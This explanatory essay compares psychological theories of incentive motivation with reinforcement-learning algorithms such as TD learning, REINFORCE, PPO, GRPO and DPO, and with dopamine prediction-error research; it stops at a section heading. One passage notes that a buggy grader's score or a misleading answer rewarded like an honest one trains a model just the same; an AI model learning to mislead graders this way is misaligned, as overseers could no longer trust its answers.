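# How learning agents turn expected reward into motivation, and how far the comparison with human reward systems holds

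## What are reward, value and incentive motivation?

Incentive motivation is the pull that an expected reward, or a cue for it, has on behaviour. For example, a hungry woman sees the sign of a café where she has eaten well before, and goes in. The sign attracts her because of her earlier visits, and it would attract her less if she had just eaten lunch. Psychologists have studied this pull since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly in rats. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have described parts of it with the same equations that computer scientists use to train artificial agents.

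Everyday speech often doesn't separate reward, prediction, motivation and pleasure. When the woman eats, something in her brain makes her more likely to choose the same café again. In learning, reward means this strengthening signal, though psychologists also use the word for the food itself. When she sees the sign, she predicts a meal, but she could be wrong if the kitchen has closed. The sign also draws her towards the door, and this pull can change while the prediction stays the same. After lunch she knows just as well what the café serves, but she walks past. The pleasure of the meal may be separate from all of these. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews evidence that a brain can produce more "wanting" for a food without more "liking" of it.

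### Agents, policies and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to their textbook on the subject, describe such a system as an agent in an environment. The agent is whatever senses a situation and acts on it, and it can be just one part of an animal or robot. In one of their examples, it is a component that monitors the charge of a robot's battery and sends commands to the robot's controller, so the rest of the robot belongs to its environment. By the same reasoning, an animal's hunger can be part of the situation in which its decision-making system acts.

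An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a very simple agent, the policy may be a table. In an artificial neural network, the parameters determine the policy. These are the adjustable numbers that control how the network turns inputs into outputs. Their nearest equivalent in a brain is the strength of the synapses, the connections between neurons. Learning changes the parameters, which changes what the agent tends to do.

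Reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step. If a low reward follows an action, the learning process may change the policy so that the agent does something else in that situation next time. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. Barto explains in the handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that a discount factor sets this weight. At zero, only the next reward matters, and later rewards count for more as the factor approaches one.

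Value is the return an agent can expect from a situation or an action. The doorway of the café offers nothing to eat, but it has a high value for the hungry woman because a meal usually follows. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since values are only predictions of reward and would not exist without it. Agents nevertheless choose by value, because the action with the largest immediate reward may lead to little reward later. Values are also harder to determine than rewards. The environment supplies rewards more or less directly, whereas the agent has to estimate values from its own experience and keep revising them.

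It is less clear where motivation belongs in this scheme. In *Psychology*, a later chapter of the textbook, Sutton and Barto place the reward signal at the base of an agent's motivation. They treat value as a more immediate motive, because an agent that chooses by value heads for whichever next situation it rates highest. They admit that the fit is loose, since their basic framework deals with the choice of actions and has no obvious place for how vigorously an animal carries them out. For example, a hungry rat that has learned a maze runs to the food faster than a rat that is not hungry. Their statement that the agent's "sole objective" is to maximise total reward defines the problem that a designer sets. Whether a system that has learned to do well on that problem has the objective itself is a separate, contested question.

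### Training and use

Reward changes an agent's parameters during training, and those parameters continue to produce behaviour afterwards, even if reward is absent. In a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson, which Sutton and Barto describe, rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. In a later session, the lever was back but no longer delivered pellets. Rats that still had an appetite for the pellets pressed it anyway. Since they received no pellets in that session, the earlier pellets' effect on them must have caused the first presses.

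However, the rats kept learning during the test. Hsiao (2024), in *Incentive theory of motivation*, notes that even a response at full strength soon stops if it is no longer rewarded, a decline psychologists call extinction. Engineers can separate learning from acting more cleanly in an artificial network. They can stop updating its parameters and then run it for as long as they like with no reward signal. The network can still respond to unfavorable information in its current input, but a long run of failures doesn't change its parameters. Learning and acting can't be separated this way for the woman at the café, because every visit draws on what she has learned and adds to it.

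### From drive to incentive

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought of motivation as a push from bodily needs. Clark Hull, the most influential of them, held that needs such as hunger and thirst create a state called drive, which energises behaviour, and that an animal repeats whatever has reduced the drive. On this account, hunger pushes the passer-by into the café, and eating relieves it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, which revives some of Hull's ideas, describes this as the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. The paper also points out that the theory could not explain why people and animals work for things that reduce no bodily need, such as money or a light that predicts food. The café sign likewise predicts food without reducing hunger.

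An incentive, by contrast, pulls the animal toward a goal it expects, so the strength of the pull depends on what the animal has learned. The classic evidence is an experiment Leo Crespi published in 1942. As Hsiao recounts it, Crespi trained three groups of rats to run down a runway to food. After twenty trials, rats that received 256 pellets (about a full day's ration) ran at slightly over 1 metre per second, rats that received 16 pellets ran at about 76 centimetres per second, and rats that received one pellet ran at about 15 centimetres per second. Crespi then gave every group 16 pellets. The rats used to 256 pellets slowed to well below the speed of those that had received 16 all along, and the rats used to one pellet sped up to above it. Only later did both groups settle near that speed.

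This is hard to explain if reward only strengthens habits. Rats used to much larger meals should have had at least as strong a habit of running as the others, and 16 pellets is still food to a hungry animal. But they ran more slowly, as if disappointed, which suggests that their speed depended on how the reward compared with what they had learned to expect.

Hull added an incentive term, K, to his theory. He and his student Kenneth Spence proposed that, through conditioning, the sights and smells of the runway come to trigger small, partial versions of the eating response, which energise the run. *Magnitude of reward in selective learning* explains that a large meal should then produce more incentive than a small one because the rat practises the eating response more often on each trial. Later experimenters had trouble confirming that such bodily responses provide the motivation. According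 to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, psychologists now attribute it to learned expectancies or motivational states.

Hull and Spence disagreed about how incentive combines with habit and drive, as UTEP's teaching page *Kenneth Spence* explains. Hull multiplied all three together, so an animal with no drive should do nothing, however large the expected reward. Spence added incentive to drive before multiplying by habit, so either could motivate the animal without the other. Hsiao reports that rats will work for a sweet drink when they lack neither food nor water, which is easier to explain with Spence's version. Spence also disagreed with Hull about the role of reward. He thought habit comes from making the response in the situation, not from reward. In his view, reward raises incentive, which determines how strongly the animal performs what it has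 learned.

Edward Tolman distinguished learning from performance even more sharply. His evidence was latent learning, which Blodgett first demonstrated in 1929. In the experiment, as Sutton and Barto describe it, one group of rats ran a maze with food in the goal box throughout. Another group ran it with no food at first and seemed to learn very little, but rapidly caught up when Blodgett introduced food. These rats had evidently been learning the layout without any reason to show it. Tolman concluded that they had formed a "cognitive map", which they could use once they had a reason to reach the goal box. His interpretation started a long dispute between behaviourists and cognitive psychologists, but the experiment still shows that an animal's performance can badly understate what it knows, and that reward is not the only thing it learns from.

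### Why the pull depends on the body

The evidence Berridge collects suggests that relief from hunger is a surprisingly weak reward. In some studies, rats could press a bar to deliver nutrients straight into their own stomachs but never did. Even in the successful studies, they earned only about 30% of their normal calories this way. Rats that had ignored the infusion learned to press for it when it came with a taste of saccharin. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk through a stomach tube but ran to a place where they could drink it. Dogs that received a full day's calories intravenously kept eating their usual meals and became obese.

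A place where a rat has often been hungry does not make it eat more, whereas a cue for food can. Berridge concludes from findings like these that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive. He is a leading incentive theorist, and the concept of drive is still used in the field. He cites recent work in which mice avoided a flavour after experimenters paired it with artificial activation of hunger neurons, as if hunger were unpleasant in itself. But in other work he cites, mice chose to activate the same kind of neurons.

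Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates developed the framework that incentive theorists now use. In *How adaptive behavior is produced*, Bindra (1978) proposed that animals learn which events go together, and that a cue that regularly accompanies an incentive such as food gains some of its power to motivate. He argued that psychologists had been wrong to think that incentives strengthen the responses they follow. He had earlier attributed both emotion and motivation to a central state that "arises from an interaction of physiological state and incentive stimuli" (quoted in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*).

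Researchers already knew that food is more pleasant to a hungry person and warmth to a cold one. In the 1980s, Toates suggested that the body's current state also changes how strongly a learned cue attracts, so that a sign for food attracts more during hunger than after a meal. Berridge cites the everyday warning against shopping while hungry.

This dependence is only partial. Berridge also reports that if a rat has repeatedly met a cue together with the chance to eat while hungry, the cue can later make it eat when it is full. This laboratory result resembles the behaviour of a well-fed passer-by who goes into the café anyway. According to the Oxford University Press summary, people may also work for food or take drugs in response to a cue without needing either.

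### Reward condensed into parameters

The psychology and the computer science both rest on the idea that learning condenses an agent's experience of reward into its parameters, which then govern what it does. The woman outside the café does not have to recall any particular lunch, because her past lunches have changed her brain so that seeing that sign on that street makes her more likely to go in. An artificial agent is in a comparable position after training, when it no longer receives rewards and only their effect on its parameters remains.

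The history suggests some amendments to this account. Blodgett's rats learned a good deal without food rewards. If Toates is right, the same stored experience must make a cue attract an animal strongly before a meal and weakly after it. This could happen because hunger is one of the inputs to the policy, or because the brain works out the cue's attraction when the cue appears. Bindra took the second idea furthest, holding that an animal constructs every response afresh from what it currently perceives, even one that looks like a fixed habit.

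We don't yet know whether brains adjust their synapses by anything like the rules that engineers use, or whether they store the pull of a cue. People who know that reward shaped an AI system's parameters often conclude that the system wants reward, much as the woman wants lunch. To judge that conclusion, we need to know what a reward does to the parameters.

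## How does a learning algorithm store expected reward in the parameters that choose actions?

Reward can change an agent's parameters in two main ways. Some algorithms use it to improve predictions of future reward, and the agent chooses actions by comparing those predictions. Others adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so that an action becomes more likely if a high reward followed it. Many systems combine the two. Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Agents trained in these different ways may behave alike and still differ in what their parameters store about reward.

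### Learning a value from the next value

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is, in the view of Sutton and Barto, the most distinctive idea in the field. It estimates the value of a situation from the reward that comes next and the value already stored for the next situation. After each step, the algorithm computes an error:

TD error = reward + γ × (value of next situation) − (value of current situation)

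Here γ is the discount factor. The algorithm then moves the current situation's value part of the way towards the better estimate:

new value = old value + α × TD error

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves.

Suppose an agent hears a tone (the cue), waits a moment and then gets juice, which counts as a reward of 1. There is no discounting (γ = 1), the step size is 0.5, and the values of the cue and the wait both start at 0. On the first trial, the cue leads to a wait that has no value yet, so the cue's error is 0 and its value doesn't change. When the juice arrives, the error for the wait is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the wait's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the cue leads to a wait with a value of 0.5, so the cue's own value rises to 0.25 before the juice arrives.

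| Trial | Error for the cue | New value of the cue | Error for the wait | New value of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With more trials, both values approach 1 and both errors approach 0. The amount of juice stays the same, but it then has almost no effect on the parameters because the algorithm learns from the error, not from the reward itself.

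The cue's value summarizes what has followed the cue but contains no record of the juice itself, so it can lag behind events. If the juice stops on the fourth trial, the cue's value still rises to about 0.69 on that trial, because the wait is still worth 0.875 when the algorithm updates the cue's value. The wait's value then halves to about 0.44, and the cue's value starts to fall only on the fifth trial.

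Sutton and Barto describe this as learning "a guess from a guess". A Monte Carlo method instead waits until the end of the episode and learns from the actual return. In the juice example it would be quicker, since the cue's value would go straight to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. But TD learning makes better use of experience when different histories lead to the same situation. In one of the textbook's examples, an observer sees eight episodes. One begins in situation A, moves on to B and ends with no reward. The other seven begin in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. B has therefore led to a reward in six of the eight episodes. A Monte Carlo method gives A a value of 0, because the only episode that passed through A ended with no reward. TD learning, if it goes over the eight episodes repeatedly, gives A a value of ¾, because A led to B and B has a value of ¾. This is the better prediction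 as long as the expected reward from B is the same however the agent got there.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes TD learning as an extension of the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists developed in the 1970s to explain what animals learn about cues that appear together. In that model, the prediction is the sum of the weights of all the cues present. If a tone already has a weight of 1, matching a reward of 1, and a light then starts to accompany it, the error is 0 and the light's weight stays at 0 however often the reward follows. Animals in such experiments often fail to learn about the light. TD learning added time to this model, and its error signal later became the leading account of what many dopamine neurons convey.

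A large network computes values from shared weights instead of keeping a separate entry for each situation. The algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's influence on the estimate. A reward in one situation therefore also changes the values of other situations that use the same weights, including some the agent has never encountered.

An agent can turn predictions into behaviour by storing a value for each action in each situation and taking the action with the highest value, apart from an occasional random choice to keep exploring. But an action's value depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Algorithms are based on different assumptions about that, so they can store different values even when the environment and rewards are the same. Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, on a grid with a cliff along one side. The agent loses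 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off, and it takes a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning updates each value towards the best action available next, so it learns values for an agent that never takes random actions. Its agent takes the shortest route, along the edge, and sometimes falls. Sarsa updates each value towards the action the agent actually takes next. It learns a longer route away from the edge and scores better during training.

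### Changing the odds of an action directly

A policy-gradient method stores a preference for each action, and the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its preference. The agent needs no prediction of reward to make a choice. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of these methods under the name REINFORCE. He showed that their weight changes follow the gradient of expected reward, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases expected reward fastest. Individual updates can point elsewhere, but they follow this direction on average. The basic update is:

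change in parameters = α × return × ∇ log(probability of the action taken)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that most increases the chance of repeating the action, and the return sets how far to move. The logarithm makes the steps larger for rare actions. Without this correction, common actions could end up the most likely simply because the algorithm updates them more often.

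Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 and action B earns 0. Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50, and the step size is 0.4. If the agent chooses A, the preference for A rises by 0.4 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the preference for B falls by 0.2. The probability of A rises to about 0.60. Choosing A again would raise it to about 0.67. If the agent had chosen B first, the reward of 0 would have left both preferences unchanged.

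These preferences are not estimates of reward. Sutton and Barto note that adding 1,000 to all of them has no effect on behaviour, since only the differences count. In a TD learner, the value of A would settle at 1, the reward A brings. Here, the gap between the preferences for A and B keeps growing as long as A earns more than B and the agent keeps learning, so the probability of choosing A gets closer to 1.

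A policy can also store action probabilities that an agent could not get by ranking action values. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent loses 1 point per step until it gets out of a corridor of three squares that look identical to it. In the middle square, "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. An agent that chooses the higher-valued action 90% of the time and chooses at random otherwise can only go mostly right, for a return below −44, or mostly left, for a return below −82. A policy-gradient method can learn the best policy, which goes right with a probability of about 0.59 and gets a return of about −11.6.

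### Why the level of reward drops out

Basic REINFORCE is unhelpfully sensitive to the size of rewards. Suppose we add 10 to both rewards in the example, so that A earns 11 and B earns 10. A is still better by 1, but if the agent tries A first, the probability of A jumps to about 0.99, and if it tries B first, the probability of A drops to about 0.02. The updates are still correct on average. A's preference minus B's rises by 4.4 in the first case and falls by 4 in the second, an average gain of 0.2, just as with rewards of 1 and 0. But in practice the agent's first choice nearly determines which action it will keep taking for a long time.

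Subtracting a baseline from the return before updating solves this problem. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.5, choosing A gives +0.5 and raises the probability of A to about 0.55. Choosing B gives −0.5, which makes B less likely and so also raises the probability of A to about 0.55. The average change is the same as before, but it no longer depends on which action the agent happens to choose. With rewards of 11 and 10 and a baseline of 10.5, the updates are the same.

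Sutton and Barto prove that a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so raising some means lowering others, and a constant added to every reward cancels out of the average. They also tested the effect of a baseline on a task with ten actions whose average rewards were close to 4. With the running average of past rewards as the baseline, the agent learned as well as it did when the rewards were close to 0, but it did much worse without a baseline.

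A baseline also means that a reward's sign doesn't determine whether it strengthens behaviour. The algorithm compares the reward with the baseline, so if the baseline is 10.5, a reward of 10 makes the action that earned it less likely.

### Actor and critic

A single baseline is a crude comparison when some situations are much better than others. In a good situation, even a poor action may be followed by a large return. A better baseline is the value of the situation, which the agent can learn at the same time as the policy. In an actor–critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic learns values by TD learning. The critic's error then trains both of them:

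change in actor's parameters = α × TD error × ∇ log(probability of the action taken)

Suppose the agent in the juice example can stay or leave when the tone sounds, and staying leads to the wait. The critic already assigns a value of 0.25 to the cue and 0.75 to the wait. If the agent stays, the error is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 as soon as the wait begins. If the two actions start out equally likely and the step size is 0.4, the probability of staying rises to about 0.55 before any juice arrives. REINFORCE could not have updated until the end of the episode. Sutton and Barto compare the critic's signal to conditioned reinforcement in psychology. They give the example of working for money, whose worth comes entirely from what it predicts.

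The disadvantage is that the actor also learns from the critic's mistakes. If the critic gives a useless situation a high value, the actor learns to go there until further experience corrects the critic. Sutton and Barto think this bias is often worth accepting because the critic's errors vary less than complete returns and learning is usually faster.

### PPO, GRPO and language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the situation. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a half-finished answer is then the probability that the model will reach a correct answer by continuing from there. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) use this definition in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, where they look for signals of value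 inside such models.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, is an actor–critic method that limits how much the policy gains from any one update. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the advantage of an action as the action's value minus the value of the situation. PPO multiplies this advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and it caps the ratio. With a cap of 20%, for example, an action with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old probability. This makes it harder for one lucky result to change the policy a lot. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), a standard PPO set-up for a language model includes the policy, a critic that learns alongside it, and a frozen reference model.

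The critic is a burden. It is typically as large as the policy itself, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that it is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares them with one another:

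advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ (group's standard deviation)

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only about 0.58, and the wrong one about −1.73. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage on a question the model usually fails. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the model then learns nothing from the question, apart from the effect of any penalty for diverging from the reference model.

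GRPO discards even more information about reward than subtracting a baseline does. Reward pairs of 1 and 0, 11 and 10, and 100 and 0 all give the same advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and then divides by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model becomes more like the answers that the grader marked correct and less like the others.

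The algorithm also cannot identify which part of an answer earned the reward. In the version that *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) describes, a rule-based checker scores the whole answer, and every token gets the same advantage. A pointless or mistaken step therefore becomes more likely if the final answer is correct. Training on many samples should often correct this, since mistaken steps lead to wrong answers more often than sound ones do, but it does not correct a harmless habit that usually accompanies correct answers.

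### Staying close to the starting policy

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned to imitate a vast amount of text. Developers usually want to keep most of this, so they often subtract a penalty from the reward:

objective = expected reward − β × (divergence from the reference policy)

The reference policy is usually the model as it was at the start of this training. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the learned reward is accurate, and it prevents the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

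This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward ÷ β)

Suppose a model gives its first answer with a probability of 0.9 and its second with a probability of 0.1. The first earns a reward of 0, the second earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight is 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9, and the second answer's weight is 0.1 × e², or about 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 1.64, gives new probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.

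The probability of the second answer has risen only from 0.10 to 0.45, although it is the only answer that earns a reward. The expected reward is now 0.45 and the penalty is about 0.20, which leaves 0.25. The original policy scores 0.10, with no penalty. A policy that always gave the second answer would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of about 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The best probability for the second answer is above 0.999 with a β of 0.1 but only about 0.12 with a β of 5, because a larger β makes the penalty heavier.

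The result depends on the starting point as much as on the reward. The trained model still gives the unrewarded answer more often than the rewarded one, so someone who saw only its behaviour might well guess wrongly which answer was rewarded. With the same reward and a β of 0.5, an answer with a starting probability of 0.001 would reach only about 0.007, and an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Real training may also stop before it reaches the solution, and a network may be unable to represent the solution exactly.

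### Recovering the reward from two policies

The formula also works in reverse. If we know the trained policy and the reference policy, we can calculate

β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability)

for each answer. In the example, this is about −0.25 for the first answer and 0.75 for the second. The difference is 1, which is exactly the difference between the rewards. The individual numbers are wrong by 0.25, and the two policies alone can't correct this. Rewards of 100 and 101 would have produced the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general version: two reward functions lead to the same best policy if, for each prompt, they differ only by a constant.

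Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this result to train a language model without a separate reward model. Developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a network to predict a reward from those choices, and then train the language model on that reward. The second step normally assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the rewards. A difference of 1 means that people prefer the better answer about 73% of the time. Since the two policies determine this difference, Rafailov and colleagues could put them into the formula for the probability in place of the rewards. The unknown constant cancels, which leaves the ordinary problem of predicting which answer people prefer.

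DPO training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with the largest changes where the model's implied rewards put the two answers in the wrong order. If people preferred the second answer in the example 73% of the time, a flexible enough model with plenty of data and a β of 0.5 would again give the two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If people always preferred the second answer, no finite difference in reward would fit their choices, and training would keep pushing its probability towards 1.

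In the 2023 experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts better than summaries written by people about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is "secretly" a reward model. This is true in the limited sense that the ratio between the trained and the original probabilities ranks answers as a reward model would, and a researcher who has both models can compute it. But the trained model doesn't contain the original one as a separate part, and it generates text without calculating the ratio. DPO also trains on people's choices between answers, not on a numerical reward. The implied reward describes how training changed the model, and the mathematics doesn't show whether anything inside the network represents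 it.

### What the parameters keep

A policy records how actions compare with their alternatives. Xu and colleagues use an idealised formula that shows this. For an agent that does as well as possible while keeping its choices somewhat random, the logarithm of an action's probability is proportional to the action's value minus the value of the situation. This difference is called the action's advantage. The policy contains each action's advantage but not the value of the situation itself, so an agent may choose exactly the same way between rewards of 1 and 0 in one room as between rewards of 101 and 100 in another.

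The level of reward can still affect what the agent learns about earlier choices. If the agent has to choose which room to enter, a policy that has learned from the consequences will favour the second room. The level has no effect only where no earlier choice depends on it. A language model that answers single questions doesn't choose which question it gets, so a reward that is the same for every answer to a question has no effect on what the model learns.

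The update also omits the source of the reward. It contains only the number, so a score of 1 from an expert who understood the answer has the same effect as a score of 1 from a checker with a bug. If honest and misleading answers earn the same scores, these algorithms treat them alike. The parameters may still reflect the source indirectly, because different graders reward different things. For example, a model that has learned from a grader that favoured long answers may write at length. But this habit reflects only what the grader favoured, and it could have come from another grader or from imitation before any reward arrived.

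Developers often discard the critic as well. It supplies errors during training, but once learning has stopped, removing it changes none of the actor's choices. If the actor and critic are separate networks, the finished agent may therefore lack the part that most plainly predicted reward. The remaining network may still have information about value. Xu and colleagues report signals inside language models that predict success. Such signals could be useful for choosing the next token, though the algorithm doesn't require the actor to have them in any particular form.

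Parameters that suit one setting may not suit another. The Q-learner in the cliff example learned values that suited an agent that never acts at random, and it fell because it sometimes acted at random. Rafailov and colleagues trained their summarising models on Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. The rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones fell to 36% for the DPO model and 26% for the PPO model. Part of the drop may be due to better human summaries in the news collection. But neither method guarantees good results in situations that training didn't cover, because no rewards or preferences corrected the parameters there.

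### Working out values at the moment of choice

All the methods so far are model-free, meaning they learn values or action probabilities without learning how the world works. A model-based agent stores what its actions lead to and how rewarding the outcomes are, and uses this to work out the best action when it has to choose. Sutton and Barto explain the difference with a hypothetical rat in a maze. The rat turns left or right at each of two junctions, and each of the four routes ends in a box with a reward. The reward is 0 for left then left, 4 for left then right, 2 for right then left, and 3 for right then right.

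A rat with cached values has learned from many runs that turning left at the first junction is worth 4 and turning right is worth 3. It goes left and then right, without needing to know what is in the box. A planning rat remembers the layout and the contents of the boxes. It compares the four routes and makes the same choices, so these choices don't show which method a rat is using.

Suppose the best box drops from 4 to 1, and an experimenter puts the rat directly into that box so it learns of the change. On its next run, the planning rat goes right twice and gets 3. The other rat's cached values for turning at the junctions haven't changed, because it hasn't made those turns since. If it learns by Q-learning with a step size of 0.5 and always takes the action with the highest value, it needs three runs before it changes course. On the first run, the value of its second turn falls from 4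 to 2.5, but the value of the first turn stays at 4, because the algorithm updated it from the old value of the second. After the next run, the first turn is worth 3.25, still more than the 3 for going right. After the third, it is worth 2.5, so the rat goes right on the fourth run.

Planning is slower at the moment of choice and can take far more computation. A maze with twenty junctions in a row has more than a million routes. Planning also depends on predictions that may be wrong. The online essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* stresses that the kind of planner it describes can't use the real reward function to evaluate an outcome the planner is only imagining. The planner has to learn what is rewarding from the rewards it has received, so it too stores expected reward in its parameters. But it attaches that expectation to outcomes, so it can choose a different action as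 soon as its beliefs about the route or the outcome change. Many systems combine the two approaches by looking a few steps ahead and then using a cached value for everything beyond.

The labels describe only the learning algorithm. As the same essay points out, a network that learned by a model-free method may or may not plan, depending on the details of its architecture. For example, a language model trained with GRPO may learn to reason about the consequences of several answers before it gives one, if doing so has led to more correct answers. Training would then have stored a procedure for choosing in the parameters, in addition to any fixed preferences, and the model could respond to new information in its prompt without a change to its weights. The algorithm alone doesn't determine what the model will reason about, or whether it will ever reason about reward.

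## Does the brain learn from reward by the same rule?

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, produce a signal that looks very much like the TD error. These cells are few, but their branches spread widely, so a burst of firing can release dopamine in many places at once. According to the dopamine reward prediction error hypothesis, this release reflects the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The hypothesis also holds that the release adjusts synapses much as a critic's error adjusts an artificial agent's parameters.

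Most of these neurons belong to two neighbouring groups, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. They send signals mainly to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps choose actions and form habits. The VTA connects mainly to the lower part, or ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. This route is called the mesolimbic pathway. The substantia nigra connects mainly to the upper part, or dorsal striatum, and to the tail at the back of the striatum.

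Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed how this anatomy could carry out TD learning. Dopamine neurons receive information from many regions about reward and changes in predicted reward, add it up, and broadcast the result. In the striatum, dopamine axons end on the same tiny spines as axons from the cortex, so a pulse of dopamine could change the strength of cortical inputs that were active at the time, and these strengths would be the parameters. In a common version of this scheme, the ventral striatum is the critic and the dorsal striatum is the actor.

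Even if the scheme is right, the brain's rule differs from the one that trains large artificial networks, which computes a separate correction for every weight. A broadcast pulse of dopamine doesn't contain a separate correction for each synapse, so its effect on each synapse has to depend on that synapse's own activity.

### Recordings from monkeys

The hypothesis grew out of recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever for a drop of fruit juice when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its usual rate when the juice would have come. That was more than a second after the light, and nothing else marked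 the moment, so their firing must have depended on a prediction of when the juice was due.

The TD error behaves the same way. In the earlier example of a tone and juice, the error at the juice shrinks to 0 as the agent learns to expect it. But the tone comes without warning, so it produces an error equal to its learned value, which grows to 1. If the juice then fails to come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

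Schultz and his co-authors report these responses in 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons. The cells responded alike to juice and apple, but did not show the same bursts to a puff of air or salty water. When expected juice came half a second early or late, they fired to it again. Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues later found in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors* (2015) that dopamine neurons in mice subtract expected reward from actual reward, as the TD equation does. Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine responses and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

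The match also depended on an assumption about timing. The model gave each moment after the light its own weight, so it could learn when the juice was due. Schultz and his co-authors acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a cue in the time between the cue and the reward.

### Adding an error where there should be none

Recordings alone can't show that animals learn from the dopamine signal. A better test uses blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in the 1960s. As described earlier, an animal learns little about a light if it appears with a tone that already predicts the reward. If dopamine supplies the missing prediction error, an artificial burst of dopamine when the reward arrives should make the animal learn about the light.

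Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tried this with optogenetics, which uses genetic changes to make chosen neurons respond to light. Rats first learned over 14 or 15 sessions that a sound predicted sugar water, then trained for four days with the sound and a flashing light together. In one group, a laser made dopamine neurons in the VTA fire for one second as the sugar water arrived. A control group received the same stimulation between trials, and a second control group received the laser pulses but lacked the gene that makes neurons respond to them.

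The next day, the flashing light came on alone, with no sugar water. On the first trial, rats from the first group spent more time at the reward port than rats from either control group, though the difference was only a trend when averaged over all three test trials. The rats had last received stimulation a day earlier, so what they had learned about the light had lasted overnight. Steinberg and colleagues also tested what happened when they replaced the expected sugar water with plain water, or left it out. Rats normally lose interest after such a change, but those that received stimulation at the time of the missing reward kept going to the port. Some of this difference remained a day later, without any stimulation.

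To check whether the stimulation had simply made the sugar water more valuable, the experimenters paired stimulation with one of two flavours, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. Related experiments point to the same conclusion. Dudhabhate and Costa cite work in which briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative error. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020) reports that mice learned from the dopamine signal at the outcome of a choice but not from the signal at the cue before it.

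These experiments are strong evidence that dopamine can cause learning, but they leave open what the animal learns. In three rat experiments, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) found that stimulating dopamine neurons led the rats to associate the preceding cues with the events that followed, including events that had no value, but did not give the cues any value of their own. A model-based agent uses such associations, but a TD learner that stores only cached values could not learn them.

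### Dopamine that rises on the way to a reward

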